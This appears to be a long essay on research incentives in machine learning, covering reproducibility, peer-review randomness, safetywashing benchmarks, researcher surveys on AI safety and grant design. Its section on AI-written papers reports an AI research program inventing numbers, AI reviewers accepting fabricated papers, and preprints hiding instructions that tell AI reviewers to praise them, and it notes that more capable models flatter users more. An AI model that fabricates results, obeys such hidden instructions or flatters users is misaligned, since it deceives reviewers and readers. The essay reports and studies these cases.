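Mistakes may be easier to repair in machine learning, however. Hill and Stein contrast a protein structure, which a second team has to solve almost from scratch, with a survey of egg proteins from many bird species, to which a later scientist can simply add more species. A machine learning paper with shared code is like the egg survey if its experiment takes an afternoon on one processor, but more like the protein structure if it takes weeks on thousands of processors.

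### Four faults in machine learning papers

Critics within machine learning had been complaining about careless work for years. Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, described four faults that they suspected were becoming more common:

- Authors present speculation as explanation. The paper that introduced batch normalisation, a popular technique for training neural networks, said that it worked by reducing something called internal covariate shift. The paper never defined this precisely enough for anyone to test the claim, but later authors repeated it as fact.
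- They don't find out what caused an improvement. A group may change five parts of a system, report a higher score and never test the changes one at a time. Lipton and Steinhardt cite work by Melis and colleagues, who found that several gains credited to clever new language models really came from better tuning. A design that had hardly changed since 1997 did best once they had tuned it properly.
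- They use mathematics to impress. Early in Lipton's doctorate, an experienced postdoc told him that a paper needed more equations, because reviewers tend to take equations as a sign of depth.
- They use words that promise too much. Researchers had begun to say "reading comprehension" when they meant accurate predictions on a particular dataset. On one such dataset of news stories, a reader could answer 73 percent of the questions from a single sentence.

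The second fault is the most clearly linked to competition, since a new design is easier to publish than careful tuning. But Melis and colleagues published a paper by showing that earlier claims were wrong. Competition for credit can reward people who correct mistakes, as its defenders would expect, if reviewers value corrections.

Reviewers often seem not to reward comparisons of existing methods. Karl and colleagues argue that researchers seldom re-implement and compare these methods because they have a much better chance of publishing a new one. They also cite an analysis of contests on Kaggle, a website where people compete to make the best predictions from a dataset. In several contests, the winner's margin was smaller than the random error in the scoring, so the winning method may have been no better than its rivals.

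Karl and colleagues' most worrying example comes from the Covid-19 pandemic, when researchers hurried to build programs to detect the disease or predict its course. Reviewers of this work identified 2,212 studies, examined the 62 most promising and found no program fit for clinical use. Haste and poor data may both have been partly to blame. Many of the researchers presumably wanted to help patients as well as to publish first.

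Lipton and Steinhardt chose their examples, several from their own papers, and didn't count how often each fault occurred. They speculated that the causes might include the field's rapid growth, a shortage of experienced reviewers, and rewards for citations and attention. They acknowledged that standards for repeating experiments had improved greatly over the previous decade.

A survey could show how common it is for machine learning researchers to try many ideas on a benchmark and publish only the one that worked. Bell and Kampman (2021), in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*, suggest repeating in machine learning the anonymous survey that John and colleagues gave to psychologists. Of those psychologists, 67 percent admitted to selective reporting and 54 percent to devising a hypothesis after seeing the results.

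### New pictures for old programs

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected new test images for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 after researchers had competed on the original ones for almost a decade (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019). If competition had mainly taught researchers to exploit quirks of the original images, the newest models, which were the product of the most tuning, should have done especially badly on the new ones.

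The newest programs lost slightly less accuracy than the older ones. The table shows how often five well-known programs named the right object on the first guess.

| Program | Old ImageNet pictures | New pictures | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, the 2012 contest winner | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| NASNet Large | 82.5% | 72.2% | 10.3 |
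| PNASNet Large | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |

Across all the programs they tested, Recht and colleagues could predict the new accuracy closely with the formula

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

Each one-point gain on the old pictures therefore came with a gain of about 1.1 points on the new ones. On CIFAR-10 the corresponding gain was about 1.7 points. Chance couldn't explain the overall drop, because with 10,000 new pictures the margin of error was at most one percentage point. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest of the pictures they had gathered, the programs got almost exactly their old scores.

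This result gives both sides some support. Defenders of competition can point out that a decade of chasing one score produced methods that really were better, and that the score ranked them in nearly the right order. Critics can reply that a slight change in the pictures lowered the best program's accuracy by about as much as the field had gained in five years. Companies and journalists who said that such programs had surpassed humans were relying on a score that depended heavily on which pictures were chosen.

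The result gives less reason to trust small gains. PNASNet led NASNet by 0.4 points on the old pictures, but the lead disappeared on the new ones. In the full ranking, PNASNet fell from first to third, while NASNet rose from fourth to first. Students often compete for a place at a conference with improvements of about this size. The test supports using the leaderboard to identify large differences between methods, but when a paper's main claim is a half-point gain, that gain may be due to luck.

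### Crowding onto a few datasets

Competition can also draw researchers to the same few datasets, because reviewers already know them. In *Machine Learning that Matters* (2012), Kiri Wagstaff argued that the UCI archive, a popular collection of small datasets, had drawn too much effort towards sorting things into categories and predicting numbers. Other problems received less attention because the archive had few datasets to test them on.

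Bernard Koch and colleagues measured the crowding in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021), using records of which papers used which datasets between 2015 and 2020. Researchers working on a given task increasingly concentrated on a few datasets, many of them made by other people for different tasks. Across the field, datasets from twelve institutions, most of them famous universities or large companies, accounted for more than half of all uses.

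This is roughly what the model of credit-seekers predicts, since they crowd onto the problem with the most credit. But researchers can't compare methods without some concentration, and good datasets are expensive to make. Koch and colleagues' figures show that the crowding increased, but they can't show how much came from competition or whether spreading out would have produced better methods.

### How much luck decides acceptance

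Competition rewards good work only if reviewers can recognise it. NeurIPS has twice tested its reviewing by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two committees that made their decisions independently.

If two committees each accepted a share *a* of the papers at random, they would disagree on a share 2*a*(1 − *a*) of all the papers, and each would reject a share 1 − *a* of the papers that the other accepted. The table compares the results with these figures, setting *a* to the share that the committees actually accepted.

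| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two decisions | 166 | 882 |
| Accepted by both committees | 22 | 99 |
| Accepted by only one | 43 (26%) | 203 (23%) |
| Disagreement in a lottery | 39% | 35% |
| Share of one committee's acceptances that the other rejected | 49% | 51% |
| The same share in a lottery | 74% | 77% |

In 2021, for example, the two committees made 401 acceptances between them. Of these, 198 were for the 99 papers that both accepted, and the other 203 were for papers that only one accepted, so about half the acceptances depended on which committee read the paper. (People often quote 57 percent for 2014. That figure assumes that each committee accepted 22.5 percent of its papers, whereas they actually accepted about 26 percent.)

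The committees did clearly better than a lottery, and mostly agreed about which papers to reject. They were much worse at choosing among the rest. Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who had run the 2014 conference, later compared the reviewers' scores with citations. Among rejected papers that were published elsewhere, those with higher scores received more citations, but among accepted papers the scores didn't predict citations.

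Consistency hardly changed between the two experiments, although submissions had grown more than fivefold. So growth alone doesn't seem to have made the decisions more random by 2021. The experiments can't show whether the committees were right when they agreed, since both committees might have undervalued the same unfashionable topic.

Random acceptance decisions weaken the reward for careful work. Suppose a student's paper has a 50 percent chance of acceptance at any conference. If she submits it to up to three in turn, it has an 87.5 percent chance of getting in. Three more months of experiments might raise its chance at the first conference to 60 percent, but if employers count papers, she has good reason to spend that time writing another one.

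### How poor methods can spread

Selection can also make a field's methods worse, as it did in Smaldino and McElreath's simulation of honest laboratories.

An invented example shows how this might work in machine learning. Two laboratories each try 20 changes to a program, none of which really helps. Each change has a 5 percent chance of raising the score enough to publish by luck alone. The first laboratory publishes any change that seems to work, so it has a 64 percent chance of getting at least one paper. The second tests every success again on new data and publishes only if the gain reappears, so its chance is 5 percent. Both report exactly what they found, but the first laboratory's students will have more papers when they apply for jobs, and they will probably run their own laboratories the way they learned to.

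Smaldino and McElreath found that repeating other people's experiments slowed the decline in their simulation but didn't stop it. They also looked at about 50 years of research in psychology and related fields. Methodologists had warned throughout that studies were too small, yet the average study had only about a 24 percent chance of detecting a small effect. This fits the idea that selection can outweigh good advice, although researchers may also have kept their studies small to save money.

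The rebuilt ImageNet test suggests that selection hadn't ruined image recognition research by 2019. Thousands of people reused the field's most popular methods, and a method that had succeeded only by luck would probably have failed when they tried it. But most papers attract few readers, and nobody tries to repeat their results. A habit like the first laboratory's could spread among those papers without anyone noticing.

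### AI-written papers and reviews

Language models have made it easier to write both papers and reviews. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes several tests of what happens when researchers leave the work to these systems. In one, Beel and colleagues (2025) examined the AI Scientist, a program from the company Sakana that runs experiments and writes them up. Five of its twelve proposed experiments failed because of coding errors, and four of the seven resulting papers contained wrong or invented numbers. Newer programs may make fewer such mistakes, but an error can be hard to see in a finished paper. In another test, auditors who saw only the papers were right 54 percent of the time about whether something was wrong, compared with 82 percent when they also had records of how the work was done.

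AI reviewers can be easy to fool. In a test called BadScientist, programs wrote papers about experiments that never took place, and some AI reviewers accepted up to 82 percent of them. Some reviewers raised doubts about a paper's honesty but still scored it high enough for acceptance. AI reviewers may also overlook original work. In a study of 139 Austrian grant proposals, human judges were more likely to select proposals that people had rated as novel, but a language model was not.

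Reviewers at the main conferences were already using language models to write reviews. Pangram Labs, a company that sells software for detecting AI text, estimated that about 21 percent of the reviews for ICLR 2026 were entirely AI-generated. Detection software makes mistakes, so the exact share is uncertain. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found 17 preprints containing hidden instructions for AI reviewers to praise them.

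Conferences responded with new rules, and some punished negligent reviewers by rejecting their own submissions. CVPR 2025 rejected 19 papers that it would otherwise have accepted, because an author of each had been a highly irresponsible reviewer. ICLR 2026 required authors and reviewers to disclose their use of language models. ICML 2026 rejected 497 papers, about 2 percent of its submissions, because a reviewer linked to each had used a language model after agreeing not to. The organisers had hidden instructions in the papers they sent out for review, telling any language model to include particular phrases. This method catches only people who paste in a whole paper and don't read the result carefully, so it probably missed others.

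Liu and colleagues' own contribution is a mathematical model of how authors and reviewers might push each other towards worse work. Authors choose either exploratory research or research designed mainly to get accepted. Reviewers either check a paper carefully or rely on superficial signs of quality. Let *x* be the share of authors who aim at acceptance and *y* the share of reviews that are superficial. The advantage of each shortcut over the more careful choice is then

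- for authors, α + β*y*
- for reviewers, γ + κ*x*

If β is positive, superficial reviewing increases the reward for aiming at acceptance. If κ is positive, a large number of papers aimed at acceptance gives reviewers more reason to save time. People gradually move towards whichever choice rewards them more.

Suppose α is −2, β is 5, γ is −3 and κ is 5. Authors then do better by aiming at acceptance once more than 40 percent of reviews are superficial, and reviewers do better by reviewing superficially once more than 60 percent of authors aim at acceptance. A field below both thresholds moves towards exploration and careful reviewing, and a field above both moves the other way. Now suppose that 90 percent of authors aim at acceptance and 90 percent of reviews are superficial, and a campaign reduces the share of superficial reviews to 50 percent. Both shares are still above their thresholds,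 so reviewers drift back to superficial reviewing when the campaign ends.

A penalty for superficial reviewing lowers γ. If γ falls from −3 to −4, reviewers have a reason to cut corners only when more than 80 percent of authors aim at acceptance, up from 60 percent. Reviewers in a field where 70 percent of authors do so would no longer have that reason.

The numbers in this example are invented, and Liu and colleagues' simulations also use illustrative values. Nobody has yet measured β or κ at a real conference. Researchers have observed that programs can write faulty papers, that AI reviewers sometimes accept them, and that some human reviewers delegate their work. Liu and colleagues infer that these problems could reinforce each other until careful work is no longer worth the effort. They describe the model as a warning about a mechanism rather than a forecast for any particular conference.

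## Do these motives pull research away from safety?

About seven in ten machine learning researchers say in surveys that safety research deserves more priority, yet it makes up around 2 percent of the field by the available counts. One explanation is that researchers' motives draw them to other topics, even when they would like to see more safety work. Critics reply that the counts miss a lot of safety research, or that safety now attracts ambitious people for the same reasons as any other topic.

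### How each motive could lead elsewhere

Researchers motivated by curiosity tend to like problems they can state precisely and study in isolation. Many safety problems are messier. To find out whether a language model would deceive its users, a researcher has to decide what counts as deception, invent situations where it might occur, and rule out ordinary mistakes. Researchers who like novelty have another reason to avoid safety work, because much of it consists of checking old safeguards under new conditions.

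Some safety problems are attractive puzzles, though. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes to a picture too small for a person to notice could make a neural network mislabel it. Researchers have since written thousands of papers on such attacks, many of them presumably more out of curiosity than concern about safety.

Researchers who enjoy measurable progress need a score, and the worst failures are hard to score because they are rare. If a model gives a disastrous answer once in a million times, a test of 10,000 questions has only about a 1 percent chance of catching it. The same motive can draw researchers to safety work once somebody builds a usable test. HarmBench, for example, contains 410 kinds of behaviour that break laws or social norms, and researchers use it to measure how often an attack gets a model to comply.

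The desire for prestige draws researchers away from safety while the field is small and its papers earn few citations, as in the earlier example of two problems that bring unequal credit. It would draw them towards safety if the field were growing quickly or famous researchers took it up.

Competing to be first gives researchers a reason to publish before they have checked how their work could be misused. Suppose two groups discover how to make a language model imitate anyone's writing from a few emails. One spends two months finding out how easily fraudsters could use the method, while the other posts a preprint at once and gets most of the credit. But researchers also race to break each other's safeguards, and a group that wants to be first to defeat a new defence may expose a flaw before criminals find it. Publishing the attack before anyone can fix the flaw helps criminals too.

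Most funding goes to research that is useful for products. A company will pay to stop its chatbot from insulting customers because the insults hurt its business. It has less reason to pay for research on harms that would affect other people or happen many years later. Money can draw researchers to those subjects only if it comes from another funder, such as a foundation or a government, or if the law makes companies pay for the harm.

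Researchers who want to do good may favour speed. One who expects AI to find cures for diseases may think that people will die for every month of delay. But she would have reason to switch to safety research if she came to think that one bad accident could turn the public against medical AI for years.

Nobody knows how many researchers each of these mechanisms affects, but all except the last could keep a researcher away from safety research even if she has no opinion about it.

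### Safety work that makes systems more capable

A researcher who chooses safety may still speed up the development of more powerful systems, a side effect called a capabilities externality. For example, trainers using process-based feedback check each step of a language model's reasoning on a mathematics problem, instead of rewarding only the right final answer. This could make the model safer because a model rewarded only for answers may learn to reach them by methods nobody would approve of, and people who check the steps can object early. But this training can also make the model better at mathematics, so a company that cares only about performance has reason to adopt it.

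Whether such a side effect outweighs the benefit depends on how people respond to it. A hypothetical technique might make each answer 10 percent less likely to cause harm, but also make the model so much more useful that people ask it 20 percent more questions. Total harm would then rise by 8 percent (0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08). If rivals would have made the model equally useful a month later anyway, the technique would add hardly any extra use, and nearly all of the safety gain would remain.

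Hendrycks and Woodside urged safety researchers in 2022 to avoid work that also greatly advances AI capabilities. The main argument against this advice is that companies readily adopt a safety method that also improves their product, and may ignore one that makes it slower or less helpful. Someone who expects companies to adopt safety methods only when doing so is profitable will accept larger capabilities gains from safety research than someone who expects regulators to require those methods.

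### "Safetywashing"

Safety benchmarks can cause a similar confusion. If models score higher on a safety test simply because they are more capable, a company can train a larger model and announce progress on safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is named for the practice of presenting capability gains as safety gains, and it measures which benchmarks make this possible.

They first gave each of 26 chat models a capabilities score. They collected the models' results on 12 ordinary tests, in subjects ranging from school mathematics to medicine, and put the results on a common scale. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of results on which the models differed most. This combination was the capabilities score, and it captured about 71 percent of the variation among the models.

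Next they ranked the models by capabilities score and by their results on each safety benchmark, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. For *m* models without ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*m*(*m*² − 1))

where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models come in the same order on both lists except that the third and fourth swap places, ρ is 0.9, or 90 percent. If the order reverses completely, it is −100 percent.

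For comparison, the correlation between two capabilities tests averaged 67.5 percent. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40 percent as low. They scored every safety test so that a higher score meant safer.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
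| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts people wrote to get round safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology section | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

On about half of the safety benchmarks, scores largely tracked models' general capabilities. More capable models had more knowledge of ethics, but they also flattered users more and had more knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. A researcher who wants to reduce risk therefore has reason to work on the problems that get worse as models become more capable, and to leave those that improve to the companies already enlarging their models.

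Even two measures of the same property can give very different results. Suppose one model assigns 90 percent confidence to every answer and is right 90 percent of the time, while another assigns 60 percent and is right 60 percent of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated. But on the Brier score, a common measure where lower is better, the first gets 0.09 and the second 0.24, because the score also depends on accuracy. When Ren and colleagues compared language models, the Brier score had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone had a 20.1 percent correlation. Calibration research can therefore be distinct from capabilities research or nearly identical to it, depending on which measure a paper reports.

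Ren and colleagues suggested three reasons why capabilities work gets labelled as safety: people assume that anything from a famous safety team is safety research, companies want to look responsible, and researchers describe their work as safety to win grants. The third would mean that some safety funding pays for existing research under a new label. But they didn't count how often any of these happens.

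Defenders of the benchmarks can reply that a correlation across models doesn't show what a particular safety method does. Researchers can apply a method to one model and compare the results before and after, which holds capability roughly constant. Ren and colleagues answer that norms for controlling for capability have been weak. Early work on whether image programs could cope with blurred or noisy pictures used measures that adjusted for overall accuracy, but later papers moved away from them.

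A high correlation could also occur because the companies with the most capable models do the most safety training. Base models, which haven't yet had the training that turns them into chatbots, provide a partial check. TruthfulQA's correlation was still 69.7 percent among these models, so later training can't explain most of the correlation.

The criticism seems least fair to research on scalable oversight, which looks for ways to supervise systems whose work people can't fully check. Researchers use QuALITY and GPQA (a set of very hard science questions) because they need tasks that are difficult for a supervisor. A well-designed experiment measures how much a method helps the supervisor judge the answers, and uses the model's own score only as a baseline. Ren and colleagues object that in practice many of these methods end up as ways to answer more questions correctly.

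"Safetywashing" acknowledges that a low correlation with general capabilities doesn't make a benchmark good. A test that gave models random scores would easily meet the paper's standard. One coauthor, Dan Hendrycks, also had a stake in the outcome because he had helped create several of the tests. But these included ETHICS, which did badly by that standard, as well as WMDP, which did well.

### How many papers are about safety?

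Hendrycks went through the papers from NeurIPS 2021 by hand and judged about 2 percent of them to be safety research. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project of CSET, later used software to search a large database of publications and estimated that safety made up about 2 percent of AI research between 2017 and 2022. The number of safety articles roughly quadrupled over that period, but other AI research also grew quickly.

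Both counts end before most of the boom in language models, so they are weak evidence of the share in 2026. Even at a constant share, the number of papers would have grown a lot. Two percent of the main-track papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2025 would be about 106, enough for a student to find an audience.

How much academic research counts as safety work may depend on how safety is defined. Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh reviewed several hundred papers for *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) and found a great deal of practical safety work on existing systems, including work on robustness and interpretability. They see this as a natural extension of how engineers have long made other technologies safe. They also warn that treating AI safety as mainly about human extinction may put off researchers who care about safety but doubt that AI poses that risk.

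Someone who makes a medical program fail less often on images from an unfamiliar scanner would count as a safety researcher on their view, but might never use the word "safety". *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), a study of the methods AI safety and ethics researchers use, avoided this problem by letting its 93 survey respondents decide whether their work belonged in those fields.

Defining safety research broadly narrows the gap between what researchers support and what they do, but it doesn't show whether the most serious problems get enough attention. A field could produce thousands of papers on robust image recognition and almost none on whether a model would hide its mistakes from the people supervising it. A useful count of safety papers would report such topics separately.

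### What researchers say they want

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed authors from leading AI conferences four times. It ran the latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian news site Portfolio reports many of the figures in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

| Survey year | Respondents | Want safety research to have more priority | Year by which high-level machine intelligence has a 50% chance |
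|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 49% | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 69% | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 70% | 2047 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 72% | 2042 |

Between 2022 and 2024, respondents' forecast for high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, moved 17 years closer. Support for safety research rose by only three percentage points. According to AI Impacts, a third of respondents in both 2022 and 2023 wanted safety research to get "much more" priority, over twice the share in 2016, so most of the change in opinion came before ChatGPT.

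Respondents also became more worried. Their median estimate of the chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 10 percent in 2024. The mean in 2024 was 18 percent.

Even so, only 34 percent of them said a slower pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, while 34 percent chose a faster pace and 29 percent the current one. In an October 2026 survey of 103 AI researchers by Cybernews, a technology news site, nearly 40 percent wanted to slow down the most advanced systems, according to Playtech's Romanian report *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. With so few respondents, the margin of error is about nine points even if the sample was random.

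Respondents to the AI Impacts survey may not have had catastrophes in mind when they asked for more safety research. Eighty-three percent thought the use of AI to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46 percent for a powerful AI system with badly chosen goals. A respondent who works on detecting fake videos could reasonably say that she already does the kind of safety research she asked for.

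Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that the 2023 survey was biased towards alarm, and people worried about AI may have been more willing to answer it. Grace replied in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and that about 95 percent of people who answered at least one question finished the survey. She also offered payment to attract people without strong opinions.

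Her best evidence comes from respondents who said they had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines. They are unlikely to have taken part because of the issue, yet their median estimate of the risk was also 5 percent. This supports the risk estimates more directly than the answers about safety research. The response rate also fell from 15 percent in 2023 to 10 percent in 2024, and researchers at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented in 2024 because those companies had been publishing less.

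Zhang and colleagues found nearly the same level of support in 2019, so the finding doesn't depend on one team. A modest response bias wouldn't reverse it. If 72 percent of respondents wanted more safety research, and researchers who wanted more were one and a half times as likely to respond as those who didn't, the true share would still be 63 percent.

### Why support exceeds the work

The survey question was about society's priorities, so respondents could favor more safety research without planning to do any themselves. A specialist in speech recognition, for example, can sincerely want more of it and expect other people to do it. If most of the field thinks this way, few people will work on safety despite wide support for it.

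Researchers who say they want more safety research may also want only slightly more. Someone who thinks safety should make up 4 percent of research instead of 2 would give the same answer as someone who thinks it should make up half. The surveys don't measure how much more researchers want, so the gap between 72 percent support and 2 percent of papers is less striking than it looks.

Other researchers may want to switch to safety but find it too difficult. A robotics professor, for example, may have commitments to funders and students, and nobody nearby who can tell her which safety problems are worth studying. Even if she switches, her first few safety papers will probably be worse than the robotics papers she could have written.

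Some of these explanations predict different behaviour. If the main obstacle is the difficulty of switching topics, people who want "much more" safety research should move into it when they are between projects or have just earned tenure. If they instead expect others to do it, their topics should hardly change at those times. AI Impacts recruits its survey respondents from lists of published authors, so someone with access to the data and the respondents' permission could test this by matching answers to later papers.

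### Reaching convenient conclusions

People sometimes reason towards a conclusion that suits them without noticing. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning. A capabilities researcher has reasons to want to believe that AI is safe, or that someone else will make it safe, because otherwise she might have to give up work she enjoys or accept that it could do serious harm.

Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal who helped to develop deep learning, thinks something like this happened to him. He knew the arguments about catastrophic risk from AI for years before he acted on them. In 2023, after ChatGPT had changed his mind about how soon AI might pose such a risk, he wrote that researchers find it hard to accept that their life's work may be dangerous, and that people naturally prefer beliefs that let them feel good about their work. He has since moved his research to safety,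 and in 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that tries to design AI systems to be safer from the start.

Bengio's account is more believable because such a bias was embarrassing to admit. But he also said that human-level AI had seemed very far off, which is a simpler explanation for his earlier attitude. Someone who expected it to take fifty years could reasonably have worked on other problems. Neither Bengio, looking back, nor anyone else can easily tell how much each reason influenced him.

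People who work on AI while fearing it may rationalise differently. In 2026 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that warns about AI risks, published interviews with 12 current and former employees of leading AI companies. According to SMARTmania's Czech report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of human extinction at no less than 10 percent. He said he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risks. He may well be right about his work, but believing this also allows him to stay. Mary Phuong, also of Google DeepMind, told viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI laboratory paid her.

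The AI Impacts surveys provide some evidence against a strong form of this explanation, in which self-interest largely determines what researchers believe. If that were true, few researchers would say that their field had a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and those in industry would be much less worried than academics. But the median estimate in both groups was at least 5 percent in 2023. A researcher can still accept that a risk is real and talk herself out of doing anything about it. She may tell herself that her own papers make no difference, or that someone less careful would write them if she didn't.

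It is also too easy to accuse researchers of motivated reasoning. Capabilities researchers may dismiss the danger to protect their careers, and safety researchers may insist on it for the same reason, but knowing why someone might want to believe a claim doesn't show whether it is true.

### Incentives within safety research

Safety research has its own jobs, grants and famous researchers. A student can now choose it for the salary, or for her best chance of working at a leading company. Ambition may then bring talented people to neglected problems, as Kitcher's defence of prize-seeking would predict. It may also crowd them into whichever safety topics the best-known laboratories prefer. Ren and colleagues say that scalable oversight became popular among Google DeepMind and Anthropic researchers who belonged to the effective altruism movement, which tries to do as much good as possible, while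 the wider field took little part in that research.

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues made a broader criticism in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). They described overlapping groups, influenced by effective altruism and concern about human extinction, who recruit and persuade one another through online forums, career advice, forecasts, research and prize competitions. Large donations have funded much of this. A newcomer may find that agreeing about the danger helps her get a grant or a job, just as small benchmark gains help a student elsewhere. Members may also judge each other's work leniently because they share the same assumptions.

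This criticism is about how the community forms its beliefs, which could still be correct. Other parts of machine learning also have close networks and shared assumptions, and companies spend far more on capabilities than donors spend on safety. But a small field has fewer independent people to catch its mistakes. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes the people most worried about extinction as a small world, in which two of the best-known figures, Ajeya Cotra and Paul Christiano, are married to each other.

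Safety researchers can also depend on the companies they study. Four researchers from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. In November they reported that development there was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years. Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published report, saying that competitors could use it, so outsiders couldn't check the conclusion. According to Mother Jones, critics complained that METR relies on Anthropic's cooperation and so may be unable to act as a check on it.

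METR has reasons to overstate or understate risks. A frightening result attracts attention and perhaps donations, while one that embarrasses Anthropic could lead the company to withdraw METR's access. A university group that studies open-weight models can publish its findings without asking a company, but it can't see what happens inside Anthropic.

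## Can different rewards change what researchers study?

A funder or conference that wanted more safety research could change the rewards for doing it. Some people expect this to work well. Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside argued in 2022 that the machine learning community is unusually good at technical problems that someone has broken into small parts with a clear measure of success, and that many safety problems could be set up the same way. Sceptics expect researchers to continue their existing projects and describe them as safety research.

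A grant for safety research can change what a professor studies, or only how she describes it. Suppose she has spent years making image recognition programs cope with fog and snow. She might use the grant to study whether language models hide their mistakes, or she might run the experiments she had already planned and add a paragraph about safety. The second choice needn't be dishonest, because her research already fit a broad definition of safety. To tell whether the grant changed her work, an observer would have to compare her experiments before and after it, and find out what similar professors did without one.

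### The price of a new topic

The most direct estimate of how much money scientists want in return for changing topic comes from medicine. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) lets most applicants propose their own projects, but it also issues calls for research on narrow topics, such as childhood brain tumours, and typically sets aside $2 million to $3 million for each. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) based its estimate on these calls.

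Kyle Myers, an economist at Harvard, needed a measure of how far each call was from a scientist's earlier papers. He used an algorithm that scores two documents as similar if they share topics, especially rare ones. In simplified form,

similarity = Σ *a*ⱼ*b*ⱼ / *f*ⱼ

where *a*ⱼ and *b*ⱼ measure how prominent topic *j* is in each document, and *f*ⱼ is how common the topic is in the whole literature. If two documents share a topic that is 100 times rarer than another, it adds 100 times as much to their score.

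He then looked at who applied and found that scientists responded to the amount of money on offer, but much more to how close the call was to their existing work. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being among the closest 1 percent of scientists had roughly 100 times as much effect on applying as being at the 80th percentile.

Scientists were willing to move further from their earlier work when a call for proposals offered more money, so Myers could estimate how much more money they would want for moving a given distance. In his appendix, he gives the example of a team that has tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. Testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys would be unusually close to that work, while a vaccine against a monkey virus related to HIV would be about as far from it as a typical next project. His estimates imply that the team would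 want about four times as much expected funding to choose the HIV-like virus over dengue.

In *Scientist led or mission oriented*, an article for a London School of Economics blog, Myers (2019) estimated that getting a scientist to change their work by 30 percent would cost roughly $4 million. None of the NIH's common types of grant awards that much. Yet scientists in his data often made changes of that size, so many of them presumably had reasons other than funding.

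Myers also tested whether winning a grant changed what scientists later published. Stronger proposals are more likely to win, so he compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. The winners published more than the losers, and their papers were closer to the topic of the call. Both differences faded after four to five years.

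The grants therefore seem to have led researchers to do some new work for about as long as the money lasted. Some of the shift could still be relabelling, because an algorithm that compares words can't fully distinguish a new experiment from a new description of an old one.

A comparison of Swedish scientists suggests that a funding call on a specific topic can change what applicants study even if they don't win. In the five years after such a call, applicants moved towards its topic by about 12 percent of a standard deviation more than similar scientists who hadn't applied, and the losers moved about as far as the winners. Writing a proposal may have given the losers ideas and collaborators that they kept, and they could often find money elsewhere. But applicants may already have been turning towards the topic, and the comparison could only partly rule this out.

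Changing topic probably costs less in machine learning than in biomedicine. Myers notes that single pieces of biomedical equipment often cost more than $100,000. A machine learning researcher who moves from image recognition to testing language models can use the same processors and much of the same software. But NIH staff told Myers that they used targeted calls to fill gaps, meaning subjects that scientists had tended to avoid. A funder who wants work on neglected safety problems would also be trying to fill gaps, and might have to pay more than for a popular topic.

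Targeted money can also change who does the work. Myers found that the scientists who pursued these grants were more productive, which may have more than offset the extra cost. A safety funder could benefit in the same way if good researchers entered the field, even if their new work was close to their old work.

### Grants that allow for failure

The length of a grant can also influence what researchers study. In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), the economists Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared two ways of funding American biologists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private foundation, chose people rather than projects, supported them for at least five years, and tended to be lenient at the first review. A standard NIH grant was usually shorter, and reviewers judged a specific plan. The foundation's approach should appeal to curious researchers, and it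 eases some of the pressure on them to earn credit quickly.

Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 scientists the foundation had appointed with 393 others who had won prestigious early-career awards and mostly relied on the NIH. They weighted the second group so that the two groups had similar earlier records. After their appointment, the foundation's scientists published 39 percent more papers than the comparison group, and 96 percent more papers that ranked in the top 1 percent by citations. They also had more failures, publishing 35 percent more papers that earned fewer citations than their own least-cited earlier work. The topics of their papers also became more novel.

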